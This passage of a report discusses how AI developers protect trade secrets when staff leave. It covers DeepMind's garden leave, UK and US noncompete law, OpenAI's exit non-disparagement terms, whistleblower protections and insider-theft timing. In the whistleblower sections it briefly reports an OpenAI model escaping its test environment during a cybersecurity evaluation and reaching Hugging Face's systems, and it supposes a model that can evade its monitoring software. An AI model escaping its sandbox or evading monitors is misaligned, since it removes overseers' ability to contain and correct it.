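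The injunctions Apple describes in its complaint would require the defendants to return Apple's files, preserve evidence and stop using Apple's secrets. They would not remove anyone from a job at OpenAI, so nearly all of the 400 people who moved could keep working there and would still have everything they remember from Apple.

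## Google DeepMind's paid waiting periods

Apple and xAI went to court after they suspected particular people of taking files. As a precaution, Google DeepMind pays some departing staff in Britain to stay at home for months before they can join a rival, even if they have taken nothing. They still remember what they knew on their last working day, but some of it may be much less useful to a competitor by the time they start.

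TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) summarises Business Insider's reporting on the company's noncompete agreements. DeepMind used them to keep some staff, especially those working on its Gemini models, away from rivals such as OpenAI and Microsoft for months after they quit. Some senior researchers faced a year of garden leave, during which they would be paid but could not take another job. One former employee called a year "forever in AI" and doubted that anyone would hire a person who could not start for that long.

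Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who now works on AI at Microsoft, wrote in a public post on 26 March 2025 that DeepMind staff contacted him every week "in despair" to ask how to escape their notice periods and noncompetes. He advised people not to sign such contracts. Google replied that its contracts were "in line with market standards" and that it used noncompetes "selectively", according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing*.

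De Freitas works for a company that competes with DeepMind for researchers, so he has an interest in making it easier for them to move. The people who write to him are also likely to be the ones who most want to leave. But Google did not deny using the restraints or say how many people they cover.

### Garden leave and noncompetes in English law

Someone on garden leave is still an employee. The company pays their salary, and they owe it the same loyalty as before, so they cannot start work for a competitor. A noncompete begins when the employment ends, and English law does not require the employer to pay for it. Press accounts of DeepMind's contracts do not clearly distinguish garden leave from a noncompete.

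An employer usually needs a contract term that allows it to put a departing employee on garden leave. In *William Hill v. Tucker* (1998), the Court of Appeal refused to hold a spread-betting dealer to six months of garden leave because his contract had no such term and his skills needed regular practice. An AI researcher could make the same argument about her skills, so a careful employer includes the term in her contract.

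English courts presume that a noncompete is unenforceable. To enforce one, the employer has to show that it protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in scope, length and area, as Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform* explains. Trade secrets count as a legitimate interest. The UK Department for Business and Trade's 2025 *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses* says that judges are likely to accept noncompetes longer than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances.

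UK judges can also delete the excessive part of a noncompete and enforce the rest. When Mary-Caroline Tillman left the recruitment firm Egon Zehnder, a six-month noncompete barred her from being "interested" in a competitor, which would have stopped her from owning even a few of its shares. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court deleted the offending words and upheld the rest, whereas a Californian court would have refused to enforce any of it.

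The loser of an English case normally pays most of the winner's legal costs. A researcher who thinks her noncompete is too long may therefore wait six months rather than risk a large bill. TechRepublic reports that some DeepMind researchers in Britain considered moving to California instead. California's courts would not enforce a noncompete against them, but an English judge could still order them to comply, and anyone with a home or savings in Britain would be unwise to ignore the order. Moving also doesn't help someone on garden leave, who is still employed by DeepMind.

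### Plans to change the British rules

The Department for Business and Trade estimates that about 5 million employees in Great Britain have a noncompete, typically lasting around six months. In November 2025 it asked for views on several reforms. One would cap the length of noncompetes, perhaps at three months, and possibly longer for small companies. Another would ban them entirely. A third would ban them only below a certain salary, and a fourth would combine that ban with a three-month cap for everyone who earns more.

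A salary threshold alone would not help most AI researchers, because they earn far too much to benefit. The combined option would help them, and the department says it has heard that noncompetes hold back competition in AI. A full ban might affect DeepMind less than it appears to, because the department expects some employers to switch to garden leave. If a contract can still require a year's notice, the company can still pay a researcher to stay at home for that year.

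The Competition and Markets Authority argues for reform in its *CMA response to working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses*. TheCityUK, which represents the financial industry, says in *Our response to the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) working paper* (2026) that the proposals could undermine the competition and innovation they are meant to promote. British governments have considered reform before. A 2016 review concluded that non-compete clauses were "a valuable and necessary tool", according to CMS's *UK Government re-opens the potential for legislating on employee non-compete clauses*. In 2023 another government announced a three-month limit but did not legislate. The latest consultation closed on 18 February 2026, and ministers are not known to have chosen an option.

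### How much a wait is worth

Suppose a secret loses half its value to a competitor every six months. After *t* months, the share that remains is 2^(−*t*/6). A three-month wait leaves about 71% of the value, and a twelve-month wait leaves 25%. The answer depends heavily on the half-life:

| Time for the secret to lose half its value | Left after 3 months | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months |
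|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 6 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| 24 months | 92% | 84% | 71% |

Each month of waiting costs the employer the same salary but prevents a smaller loss than the month before. For example, a researcher might be paid $100,000 a month and know secrets that would cost her former employer $1 million if she joined a rival today, with that loss halving every six months she waits. The first month of waiting would prevent a loss of about $109,000 and the second about $97,000, so the employer should pay for only one month. If the initial loss would be $3 million, it should pay for eleven. This calculation leaves out what the researcher and the public lose while she isn't working.

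A method usually stays valuable as a secret until someone publishes it, and then loses that value all at once. The formula still works as an average if publication is equally likely in each month and has a 50% chance of happening within six months. It fails when nobody else is making progress, as with Gernot Zippe's centrifuge.

A researcher's knowledge of company secrets starts to go out of date only when she stops learning new ones. This happens on the day she resigns if the company cuts off her access then. If she works through her notice, she keeps up with the latest results until she leaves.

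Garden leave also gives the employer time to check for copied files before the person reaches a competitor. xAI found Xuechen Li's alleged copying after 17 days, so a month's leave would have been long enough to catch it. Google took ten months to find Anthony Levandowski's downloads, and it looked only after more of its staff left to join him. A year of garden leave might have delayed his company, but Google might then have taken longer to become suspicious.

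### How fast methods spread

Nobody has directly measured how long AI companies' secrets last. The companies do not announce what they were hiding or when they think a rival found out, so the evidence is indirect.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of how long it takes for better methods to halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance. The estimates range from six to eight months. At those rates, if a researcher left with a complete training recipe and waited a year before starting a new job, her recipe would need roughly three to four times as much computing power as the best new one.

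That overstates how fast a method becomes useless, because new methods often build on old ones. Nearly all language models still use the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. It has no value as a secret because they published it, but it is as useful as ever.

Another approach is to see how quickly rivals copy a breakthrough. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists gossip, job moves and reconstruction from public information as ways methods spread. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies followed within months. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) uses the same example to argue that information about AI improvements leaks quickly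 and that outsiders can copy an advance without knowing much about it.

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 about four months after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. But Buck Shlegeris notes that the work behind o1 had existed since at least November 2023, and that OpenAI kept it secret for ten months. The four months began when OpenAI announced its success, so rivals already knew the idea was worth pursuing. A researcher who left OpenAI in December 2023 and waited six months could have joined a competitor in June 2024, while the method was still secret. A twelve-month wait would have ended in December 2024, after o1's release.

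Shlegeris also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the method. If so, a company can underestimate how valuable a secret is, and might let an employee leave without a paid waiting period when a long one would have been worth the money.

Differences between finished models suggest that leads are short. Epoch AI finds that the best models with freely downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

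These gaps do not measure how long a method stays secret. A company can train its model on the answers of a rival's model and gain some of its abilities without learning how the rival produced them. A company may also be behind because it has fewer chips, even if its methods are just as good. When a company does learn a secret, it still needs time to put it to use. Epoch AI's essay assumes that a new training run takes three months, so a researcher's knowledge continues to age after she starts her new job.

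### How much of a model comes from secret methods

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much of a model's performance comes from methods particular to its developer. It uses the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A statistical model divides the differences in score among the computing power used for training, progress shared by the whole field, the developer, and everything else. A developer has "secret sauce" if its models score higher than others released in the same period and trained with the same computing power.

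For the best models, computing power accounted for 80–90% of performance. Developers' own methods mattered much more for smaller models. DeepSeek used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently. Even within the same company, the most efficient tenth of models were at least 41 times as efficient as the least efficient tenth, after allowing for release date. Companies seem to have trouble repeating their best results, so someone who knows why one training run went much better than another may have something valuable to pass on.

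The study suggests that a company without enough chips could not reach the frontier by hiring a few people who know a leader's methods. This finding is less relevant to a move from DeepMind to Anthropic or OpenAI, which already have the chips. The estimates for the leading companies are also poor, because most of them do not publish how much computing power they use and Mertens and colleagues relied on outside guesses. They estimate that OpenAI was about ten times as efficient as small developers, but the margin of error is so wide that it may have had no advantage. They also left out reasoning models, which now dominate the field.

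Mertens and colleagues treat each developer's advantage as constant over the whole period, so their results cannot show how fast it fades. Much forecasting instead assumes that better methods benefit every developer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes this assumption but acknowledges that a leading company may keep some methods to itself, in which case smaller rivals would catch up more slowly.

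A half-life of six months is a reasonable guess for a method that rivals already know to look for. It is probably too short for a method they don't know exists, which is the kind of secret an employer would most like to protect.

### What happened at DeepMind

The waiting periods have not stopped people from leaving DeepMind, which now hires about two researchers and engineers for each one who leaves, down from twelve in 2023. Nolan reports that DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East was 49% in 2022–23 but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Specialists in language models and in systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026, but only 15.6% of those who joined.

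Current and former staff told Nolan about large cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. Some researchers also disliked the shift from open-ended science to improving Gemini. Zeki Data thinks DeepMind's tighter rules on publishing may have put off research-minded staff, in which case rules meant to keep its methods out of papers contributed to people who know those methods leaving for competitors.

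Departures are a poor test of the waiting periods, which delay a person's next job but do not stop them from leaving. Zeki's figures also combine staff in Britain with staff in California, where DeepMind cannot enforce a noncompete. They do not show when each person started work at a rival, or what that person still knew that the rival did not. Without the waiting periods, even more people might have left, or more might have joined DeepMind.

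A better test would compare DeepMind's researchers in London with those doing similar work in California. If the waiting periods work, methods known in both offices should reach rivals mainly through people who left the California office. Only the companies have the records needed to check this, and competitors are unlikely to say which methods their new staff brought.

### Research on restraining people from moving

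Economists have studied noncompetes much more than garden leave. Ronald Gilson argues that Silicon Valley pulled ahead of the Boston area, where employers could enforce noncompetes, because Californian engineers were free to carry ideas from one company to another. This is plausible, but the two regions differed in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the law.

Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer (2006) checked whether people in Silicon Valley really changed jobs more often. Using monthly survey data on college-educated men in the computer industry, they found that living there raised the rate of changing employers by about 40%. Computer workers elsewhere in California changed employers about as often as those in Silicon Valley, which suggests state law matters and not only local culture. But Californians in other industries changed employers no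 more often than people in other states. Noncompetes were void for them too, so the law cannot be the whole explanation.

Michigan provides better evidence of cause and effect. In 1985 its legislators repealed a ban on noncompetes, apparently by accident, while reforming antitrust law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) used patent records to track inventors in Michigan and in states that did not enforce noncompetes. Michigan inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in those states, and the effect was larger for people with specialised skills. In later work with Jasjit Singh, Marx and Fleming found that the repeal also led inventors, especially those with the most-cited patents, to leave Michigan for states that did not enforce noncompetes. Britain may likewise lose some of its best AI researchers to California.

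These studies track where people work and don't measure whether the economy gains. Andrews, Garnero and Holttinen tried to estimate the effect on productivity in chapter 5 of the *OECD Employment Outlook 2026*, combining a survey of 6,112 firms in 15 countries with company accounts. Productivity is about 1.9% lower where noncompetes cover 10 percentage points more of the workforce. Most of the difference comes from weaker firms catching up more slowly with the leaders in their industry, as one would expect if people take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Andrews, Garnero and Holttinen warn that this is an association and that industries that use many noncompetes may differ in other ways.

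The same chapter describes the most direct evidence on whether noncompetes protect secrets, an experiment in which Bo Cowgill, Brandon Freiberg and Evan Starr randomly varied the noncompete terms in about 14,000 job offers to short-term contractors in finance. A noncompete reduced later work for competing firms by 57%. Removing it did not lead people to disclose more sensitive information, so a confidentiality agreement alone seems to have worked equally well. Another study in the chapter found that trade secret lawsuits did not increase after US states banned noncompetes.

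Some evidence supports noncompetes. The Department for Business and Trade cites a 2019 study that found 14% more training in new or better skills where enforcement of noncompetes was average than where there was none. It also cites an American agency's estimate that a national ban would either leave spending on research and development unchanged or reduce it by up to 8.1%, though the same agency expected a ban to produce more patents. A company may well invest less in research that its staff can take elsewhere, while other companies benefit from what those staff know.

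### What a delay protects and what it costs

Short-term contractors in finance are a weak guide to people who know how to train the most capable AI models, because few of the contractors can have known anything worth millions of dollars to a competitor. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of leaks. An employer can sue only over a leak it discovers, and xAI's case against OpenAI shows how little an employer may be able to discover. A waiting period works without evidence of a leak. It covers what people remember as well as what they copied, and nobody has to accuse them of anything or argue about which knowledge is skill and which is secret.

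A developer that can rely on a waiting period may also need to compartmentalise less, so its researchers can share more with each other. Economists usually count the spread of knowledge as a benefit, but some knowledge could do serious harm if misused. For example, a year's delay in the spread of knowledge about the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 could prevent real damage.

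Most of what DeepMind's researchers know gives Google a commercial lead over companies that the public has no reason to hold back, and some of it would make those companies' models safer. A waiting period delays the spread of a secret by keeping the researcher who knows it out of work, so her general skills go unused too. If fifty researchers each wait a year, the field loses fifty years of work by people who are in very short supply. New companies lose the most, because a start-up with 18 months of money cannot hold a job open for a year as OpenAI can.

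Both arguments support matching the delay to what a person knows. A one-year wait for someone who has just seen the results of DeepMind's next model is easier to defend than six months for every engineer who has worked on Gemini. Google says it is selective, but it has not published how it chooses.

### The rules in other American states

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, adopted a rule in April 2024 that would have banned nearly all noncompetes. A federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeals in September 2025. The commission still acts against individual employers. Andrews and colleagues mention a September 2025 case against a pet cremation company that had used noncompetes for nearly all its staff.

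State law therefore decides most disputes. WorldatWork, an association for pay and benefits specialists, counts seven states with comprehensive bans: California, Minnesota, Montana, North Dakota, Oklahoma, Washington and Wyoming. Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026) leaves out Montana and Wyoming. Wyoming's law has exceptions for executives and for protecting trade secrets, so an AI developer there could probably still restrain the people it most wanted to keep.

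Washington is the most important state for AI developers after California, because Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters there and several of their competitors have offices. Its governor signed a ban on noncompetes in March 2026, which will void existing and new ones from 30 June 2027, although Andrews and colleagues give the date as 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Washington State Dramatically Expands Noncompete Ban* (2026) notes that the law also covers agreements to repay or forfeit money for taking lawful work. A company that paid former employees only for as long as they stayed away from rivals would probably break the law. Garden leave should be easier to defend because the person is still employed, but most American workers can resign without notice, so the company would need a contract that requires it.

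Massachusetts still allows noncompetes of up to a year for many employees, but the employer must pay at least half the person's salary during that time or agree on some other compensation. Florida law favours employers much more. Since July 2025 it has allowed noncompetes and paid garden leave of up to four years for well-paid staff, and it requires judges to enforce them unless the employee can prove a good reason not to. A secret that loses half its value every six months would keep a quarter of its value after one year and 0.4% after four.

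## OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to speak

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. The promise did little to protect OpenAI's secrets, and it discouraged people who knew about safety or security problems from talking about them. Google DeepMind, by contrast, pays some departing researchers to wait before they join a rival.

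### The sixty-day condition

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. The units vested gradually, and employees could reasonably expect to keep those that had vested. But the company's termination letter required departing employees to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days to keep their vested units. The release contained a non-disparagement clause, which forbade criticism of the company. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the ban lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement violated it (quoted in Pixel Envy, *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*).

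Some people had much less than 60 days to decide. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted when one person asked for another week to consult a lawyer.

OpenAI also controlled when people could sell their units, which did not trade on a stock exchange. Staff could cash them in only at occasional sales that the company arranged, and its documents allowed it to exclude former employees. Someone who kept their units but could not join a sale might wait years for any money.

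Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Jacob Hilton, who had left about a year earlier, signed and later said he did so only to keep his equity.

OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested units, but the threat could still lead people to sign. Someone with $2 million in units who saw a 10% chance of losing them faced an expected loss of $200,000 for refusing. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported. No court ruled on whether OpenAI could have carried it out.

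### What OpenAI's leaders said they knew

Sam Altman wrote the day after Piper's first article that he "did not know this was happening" and should have known. Vox then published documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. Altman had signed incorporation papers in April 2023 that gave the company broad power to take back equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a termination letter that contained the 60-day condition, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed a release.

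Gizmodo took the papers to suggest that Altman did know. His signature is weaker evidence than Gizmodo suggested, because chief executives often sign long legal documents without reading every clause. It is harder to explain how he could have missed the condition in the termination letter, which stated it in one plain sentence. Kwon apologised for the distress the terms had caused.

Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units". CNBC obtained the memo, and *OpenAI Fallout* quotes it. The company said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release people who had already signed them, except where the promise bound both sides. Former employees still had to keep the company's secrets.

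### Protecting secrets and protecting a reputation

A confidentiality agreement covers information the company has kept private, whether the person revealing it praises or criticises the company. A non-disparagement agreement covers criticism, even if it is true and already public.

| What a former employee does | Breaks confidentiality? | Breaks non-disparagement? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a rival the company's unpublished mix of training data | Yes | No |
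| Says publicly that the company rushes its safety tests | Only if this reveals private details | Yes |
| Repeats criticism that newspapers have already printed | No | Yes |
| Publishes an unrepaired flaw in the system that guards the model weights | Yes | Probably |

OpenAI's non-disparagement clause would therefore have stopped a former researcher from telling the public that the company's security was poor, but not from quietly explaining a method to a new employer, which is the leak an AI developer has most reason to fear.

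The same person can be both a suspected leaker and a source of warnings. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said he had written a memo calling the company's defences against foreign spies inadequate and had shared it with board members. By his account, OpenAI accused him of leaking because he had sent outside researchers a planning document after removing anything sensitive from it. OpenAI said that his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal. The public cannot check either version, but a company's board and its government would want to hear a warning like his even if he had broken a confidentiality rule.

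### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, which suggests that current employees still feared retaliation after the company changed its policy.

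They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while no law yet covers many of the risks that worry AI researchers. They asked companies to make four commitments:

- not to prohibit criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested benefits
- to set up an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let current and former staff raise concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets
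- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

The fourth commitment is the hardest for an employer. Hilton and colleagues accept that people should use the anonymous process first and avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily. But they want staff to remain free to go to the public if a company has no adequate process. The person with the secret would have to judge what counts as adequate. An honest person can misjudge this, and nobody can withdraw a training method or the details of a security flaw once they are online.

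In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that anonymous whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards the SEC pays for useful reports. OpenAI replied that its policy protected lawful reports and that it had already changed its exit terms. A 2011 SEC rule forbids anyone to impede reports to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC has applied the rule to private companies too, and in 2023 it fined the energy company Monolith Resources $225,000 for exit agreements that made people waive their rewards. It is not known to have taken action against OpenAI.

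The following month, members of Congress Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan wrote to Altman about the company's whistleblower protections and asked whether the federal government needed to intervene (Orrick, *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses*, 2024).

### When a warning contains a secret

An employer has good reason to worry even about disclosures made in good faith. If a former engineer believes that a model can evade its monitoring software, a useful report would explain how, and that explanation would also help anyone who wanted to build or exploit such a model.

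US law deals with this mainly by limiting who may receive the secret. Section 1833(b) of Title 18, which Congress added with the Defend Trade Secrets Act, gives a person immunity under federal and state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. The person's only purpose must be to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers court documents filed under seal, which the public cannot read. It protects any "individual", so it covers former employees as well as current ones. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with staff and contractors. An employer that does not cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees under the federal act from a person it did not notify.

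The immunity does not cover telling a journalist, a safety charity or the public. It also does not authorise breaking into systems, so a former employee whose old login still worked could not safely use it to collect evidence. Because the section mentions only trade secret law, a company might still sue for breach of contract, although judges often refuse to enforce contracts that would hide crimes from the authorities.

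Even someone with a good claim to immunity may have to prove it in court. Timothy Loftus, who worked for the insurer Unum, took company documents and gave them to his lawyer. Unum sued him in 2016, and he invoked the immunity. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset because the judge did not yet know what the documents contained or how Loftus planned to use them. The judge ordered him to hand the documents over to the court.

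How much a person takes also matters. Mary Cafasso copied almost eleven gigabytes of files from a General Dynamics company after learning that it was eliminating her job, and said she needed them to prove fraud against the government. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit upheld a judgment against her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. It left open whether the law should protect a whistleblower who takes relevant documents, but found that she had copied far too much without sorting it. Congress had not yet created the immunity, which might not have helped her against a contract claim anyway. A departing employee with a concern would do better to bring a lawyer a short written account than a hard drive of company files.

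### California's SB 53 and former staff

Section 1833(b) requires a suspected violation of law, which excludes many warnings about AI. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars developers of the most powerful models from making or enforcing contracts that stop a "covered employee" from reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute, in a single incident of certain kinds, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

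A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and the definition does not mention former employees. A company would probably break the law if it presented a safety researcher still on the payroll with an exit agreement that blocked them from reporting such risks. Someone who first raises a danger a year after leaving has a weaker claim to protection, because they no longer have any responsibilities at the company.

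Early drafts of the bill also covered contractors and board members. In September 2025 legislators narrowed it to employees in safety roles, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that AI companies feared for their trade secrets and that protecting too many people would invite unfair use. His concern is reasonable, but secrecy rules can address it without excluding contractors, who often test models for dangerous abilities.

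SB 53 protects covered employees who report catastrophic risks before harm occurs, although the newspaper's comparison of whistleblower laws lists it as giving no such protection. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. The institute criticises the law's high threshold for catastrophic risk. In a recent incident described by Sayidali and colleagues, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For this protection, an employee who had foreseen the incident would have needed reason to think it could lead to a catastrophe on the scale the law requires.

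SB 53 may help former employees more by making certain conduct illegal. Large developers must now follow their own published safety frameworks and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A former employee who tells the attorney general that a company is breaking its framework is therefore reporting a suspected violation of law, so the federal immunity covers the report.

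These reports are exempt from public records requests, and state officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and cybersecurity before passing them to other agencies. The attorney general's annual summaries, which begin in 2027, must leave out anything that would compromise either.

An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report was a contributing factor in the retaliation, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, according to the Institute for Law & AI. That will not deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue. SB 53 does not mention canceling equity, but a judge might well treat that as retaliation.

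New York's general whistleblower law is broader. It explicitly covers former employees and contractors, and it protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety without requiring a catastrophe.

### The bills in Congress

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would cover former employees and former contractors, and people could not sign away their rights under it. They could report a violation of federal law, a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI. An engineer who left because the model weights were badly guarded could warn a regulator or a member of Congress. A person who proved retaliation would receive twice the lost pay, plus other damages.

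The bill protects only a "lawful act", so it may not protect someone who reveals a trade secret while reporting a danger that breaks no law. The federal immunity for trade secrets does not cover such a report, and a company could therefore argue that revealing the secret was unlawful. Leaving out the secret details would avoid this argument but might make the warning less convincing.

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues write that the amendment extends protection to contractors, although the 2025 bill already covered them. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower provisions. In October three House members introduced a bill to protect people who report wrongdoing at current or former workplaces under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (Office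 of Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). Congress is not known to have passed any of these proposals.

### What the companies publish

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024, describes an anonymous hotline and employees' right to report to the government. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven it assessed to have published its full whistleblowing policy. The others included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

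Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that some severance agreements had contained them, that the company was removing them, and that it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic employee and one of the two DeepMind signatories of the June letter, replied that his own agreement had explicitly forbidden him to reveal that it existed, and that Anthropic had since released him from it. In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety document, Anthropic promised that any non-disparagement clause would allow people to raise safety concerns and to disclose the clause itself, though such a clause could still restrict other criticism.

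Google's parent company, Alphabet, publishes a general code of conduct that forbids retaliation but was not written for AI risks. DeepMind's staff in Britain can rely on stronger legislation. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a contract cannot stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can include information that the worker reasonably believes shows a danger to someone's health or safety. Tribunals have applied the act to disclosures made after a job ends. The act protects disclosures to the press only under strict conditions.

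None of the three companies is known to publish the standard agreement it asks departing employees to sign. If one of them brought back a clause like OpenAI's, including the ban on mentioning it, outsiders would probably learn of it only from someone willing to break the agreement or refuse to sign it.

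## How an exit is handled, step by step

An exit agreement is one document in a process that should start before an employee's last day and continue for months afterwards. How far back an employer should check for taken files depends on when departing employees who take files usually do so.

### When people take files

CERT, a research programme at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected cases of insider crime since the early 2000s. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) analysed 48 of these cases, all thefts that US prosecutors had brought to court. In 56% of them, the person took something within a month of leaving. In 29%, the person had started stealing more than a month before leaving.

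The thieves took software or source code in 31% of the cases, and product information such as designs and formulas equally often. They took business plans (17%) and customer information (15%) less often. About half of the thieves had helped to create what they took, and almost three-quarters had permission to use it, so ordinary access controls would not have stopped them.

Moore and colleagues divided the cases into 27 people who acted mostly alone and 21 who belonged to a larger scheme, often to build a competing product. Of the people in larger schemes, 71% planned the theft more than a month before leaving, compared with a third of those who acted mostly alone. They also tended to start stealing earlier, with 43% beginning more than a month before leaving, compared with 19%. But 62% of the people in larger schemes took something in their last month, so a check of the last few weeks could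 catch many of them, though it might miss what they had already taken.

In a later CERT paper, *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013) tried to work out how long the check should be. They started with 93 thefts, of which only 26 had usable dates, and fitted a curve to the number of days between each person's last theft and departure. On that curve, the chance that the last theft falls within the last *d* days before departure is 1 − (1 − 0.0205)^*d*, or about 46% for 30 days, 71% for 60 and 84% for 90.

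Moore and colleagues concluded that a review of the final two months could catch about 70% of thieves. That is too strong, because the estimate comes from a curve that fits the 26 cases poorly, as they acknowledge, and a reviewer may look at the right day's logs without recognising a theft. The curve also covers only each person's last theft. Anthony Levandowski would therefore count as caught by a 30-day review, although that review would have missed his main download.

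The cases are also old, and none is known to involve an AI developer. They include only people who were caught and prosecuted, so someone who took information only in their memory would not appear. More recent figures on timing come mostly from companies that sell monitoring software. *Govt Best Practices Guide for Insider Threat* (2024), from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, warns that organisations significantly underreport insider incidents. According to Security Today, CISA's September 2026 guide cites research that put the average time to contain an insider incident at 81 days, but that figure is not limited to departures.

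The technology cases from earlier sections are a tiny sample, but they are recent:

| Person | When the copying happened | In the 30 days before leaving? | In the 90 days before or after leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Levandowski | 47 days before leaving, and again in his last month | Six documents only | Yes |
| Xuechen Li (alleged) | A week before his last day | Yes | Yes |
| Chang Liu (alleged) | From about 18 days after his last day | No | Yes |
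| OpenAI's Employee X (alleged) | Partly on his last day | At least some | At least some |
| Linwei Ding | About 8 to 19 months before he resigned | No | No |

A review of the 90 days before and after an employee's last day would cover at least some of the copying in four of these five cases. Ding's uploads show why a company also needs routine checks on everyone with access to its most valuable files.

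### What each step can reach

Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises organisations on physical and personnel security, asks employers whether they have an exit policy and who makes sure staff follow it. NPSA's *Staff Exit Strategy* says employees leave with considerable knowledge of an organisation's operations, assets and security vulnerabilities. The measures it lists, such as removing building access, deleting passwords and recovering files, deal mostly with access and property.

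The same is true of most exit procedures:

| Step | Files | Remembered specifics | Knowledge of defences | General skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing signs before notice | May prompt an early check | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Reducing access at notice | Prevents new copying | Stops the person learning more | Stops the person learning more | No effect |
| Reviewing recent activity | Can find copies | Shows what the person read | Shows what the person read | No effect |
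| Recovering devices and personal copies | Recovers them | No effect | Recovers documents only | No effect |
| Closing accounts and changing credentials | Prevents later access | No effect | Makes old passwords and codes useless | No effect |
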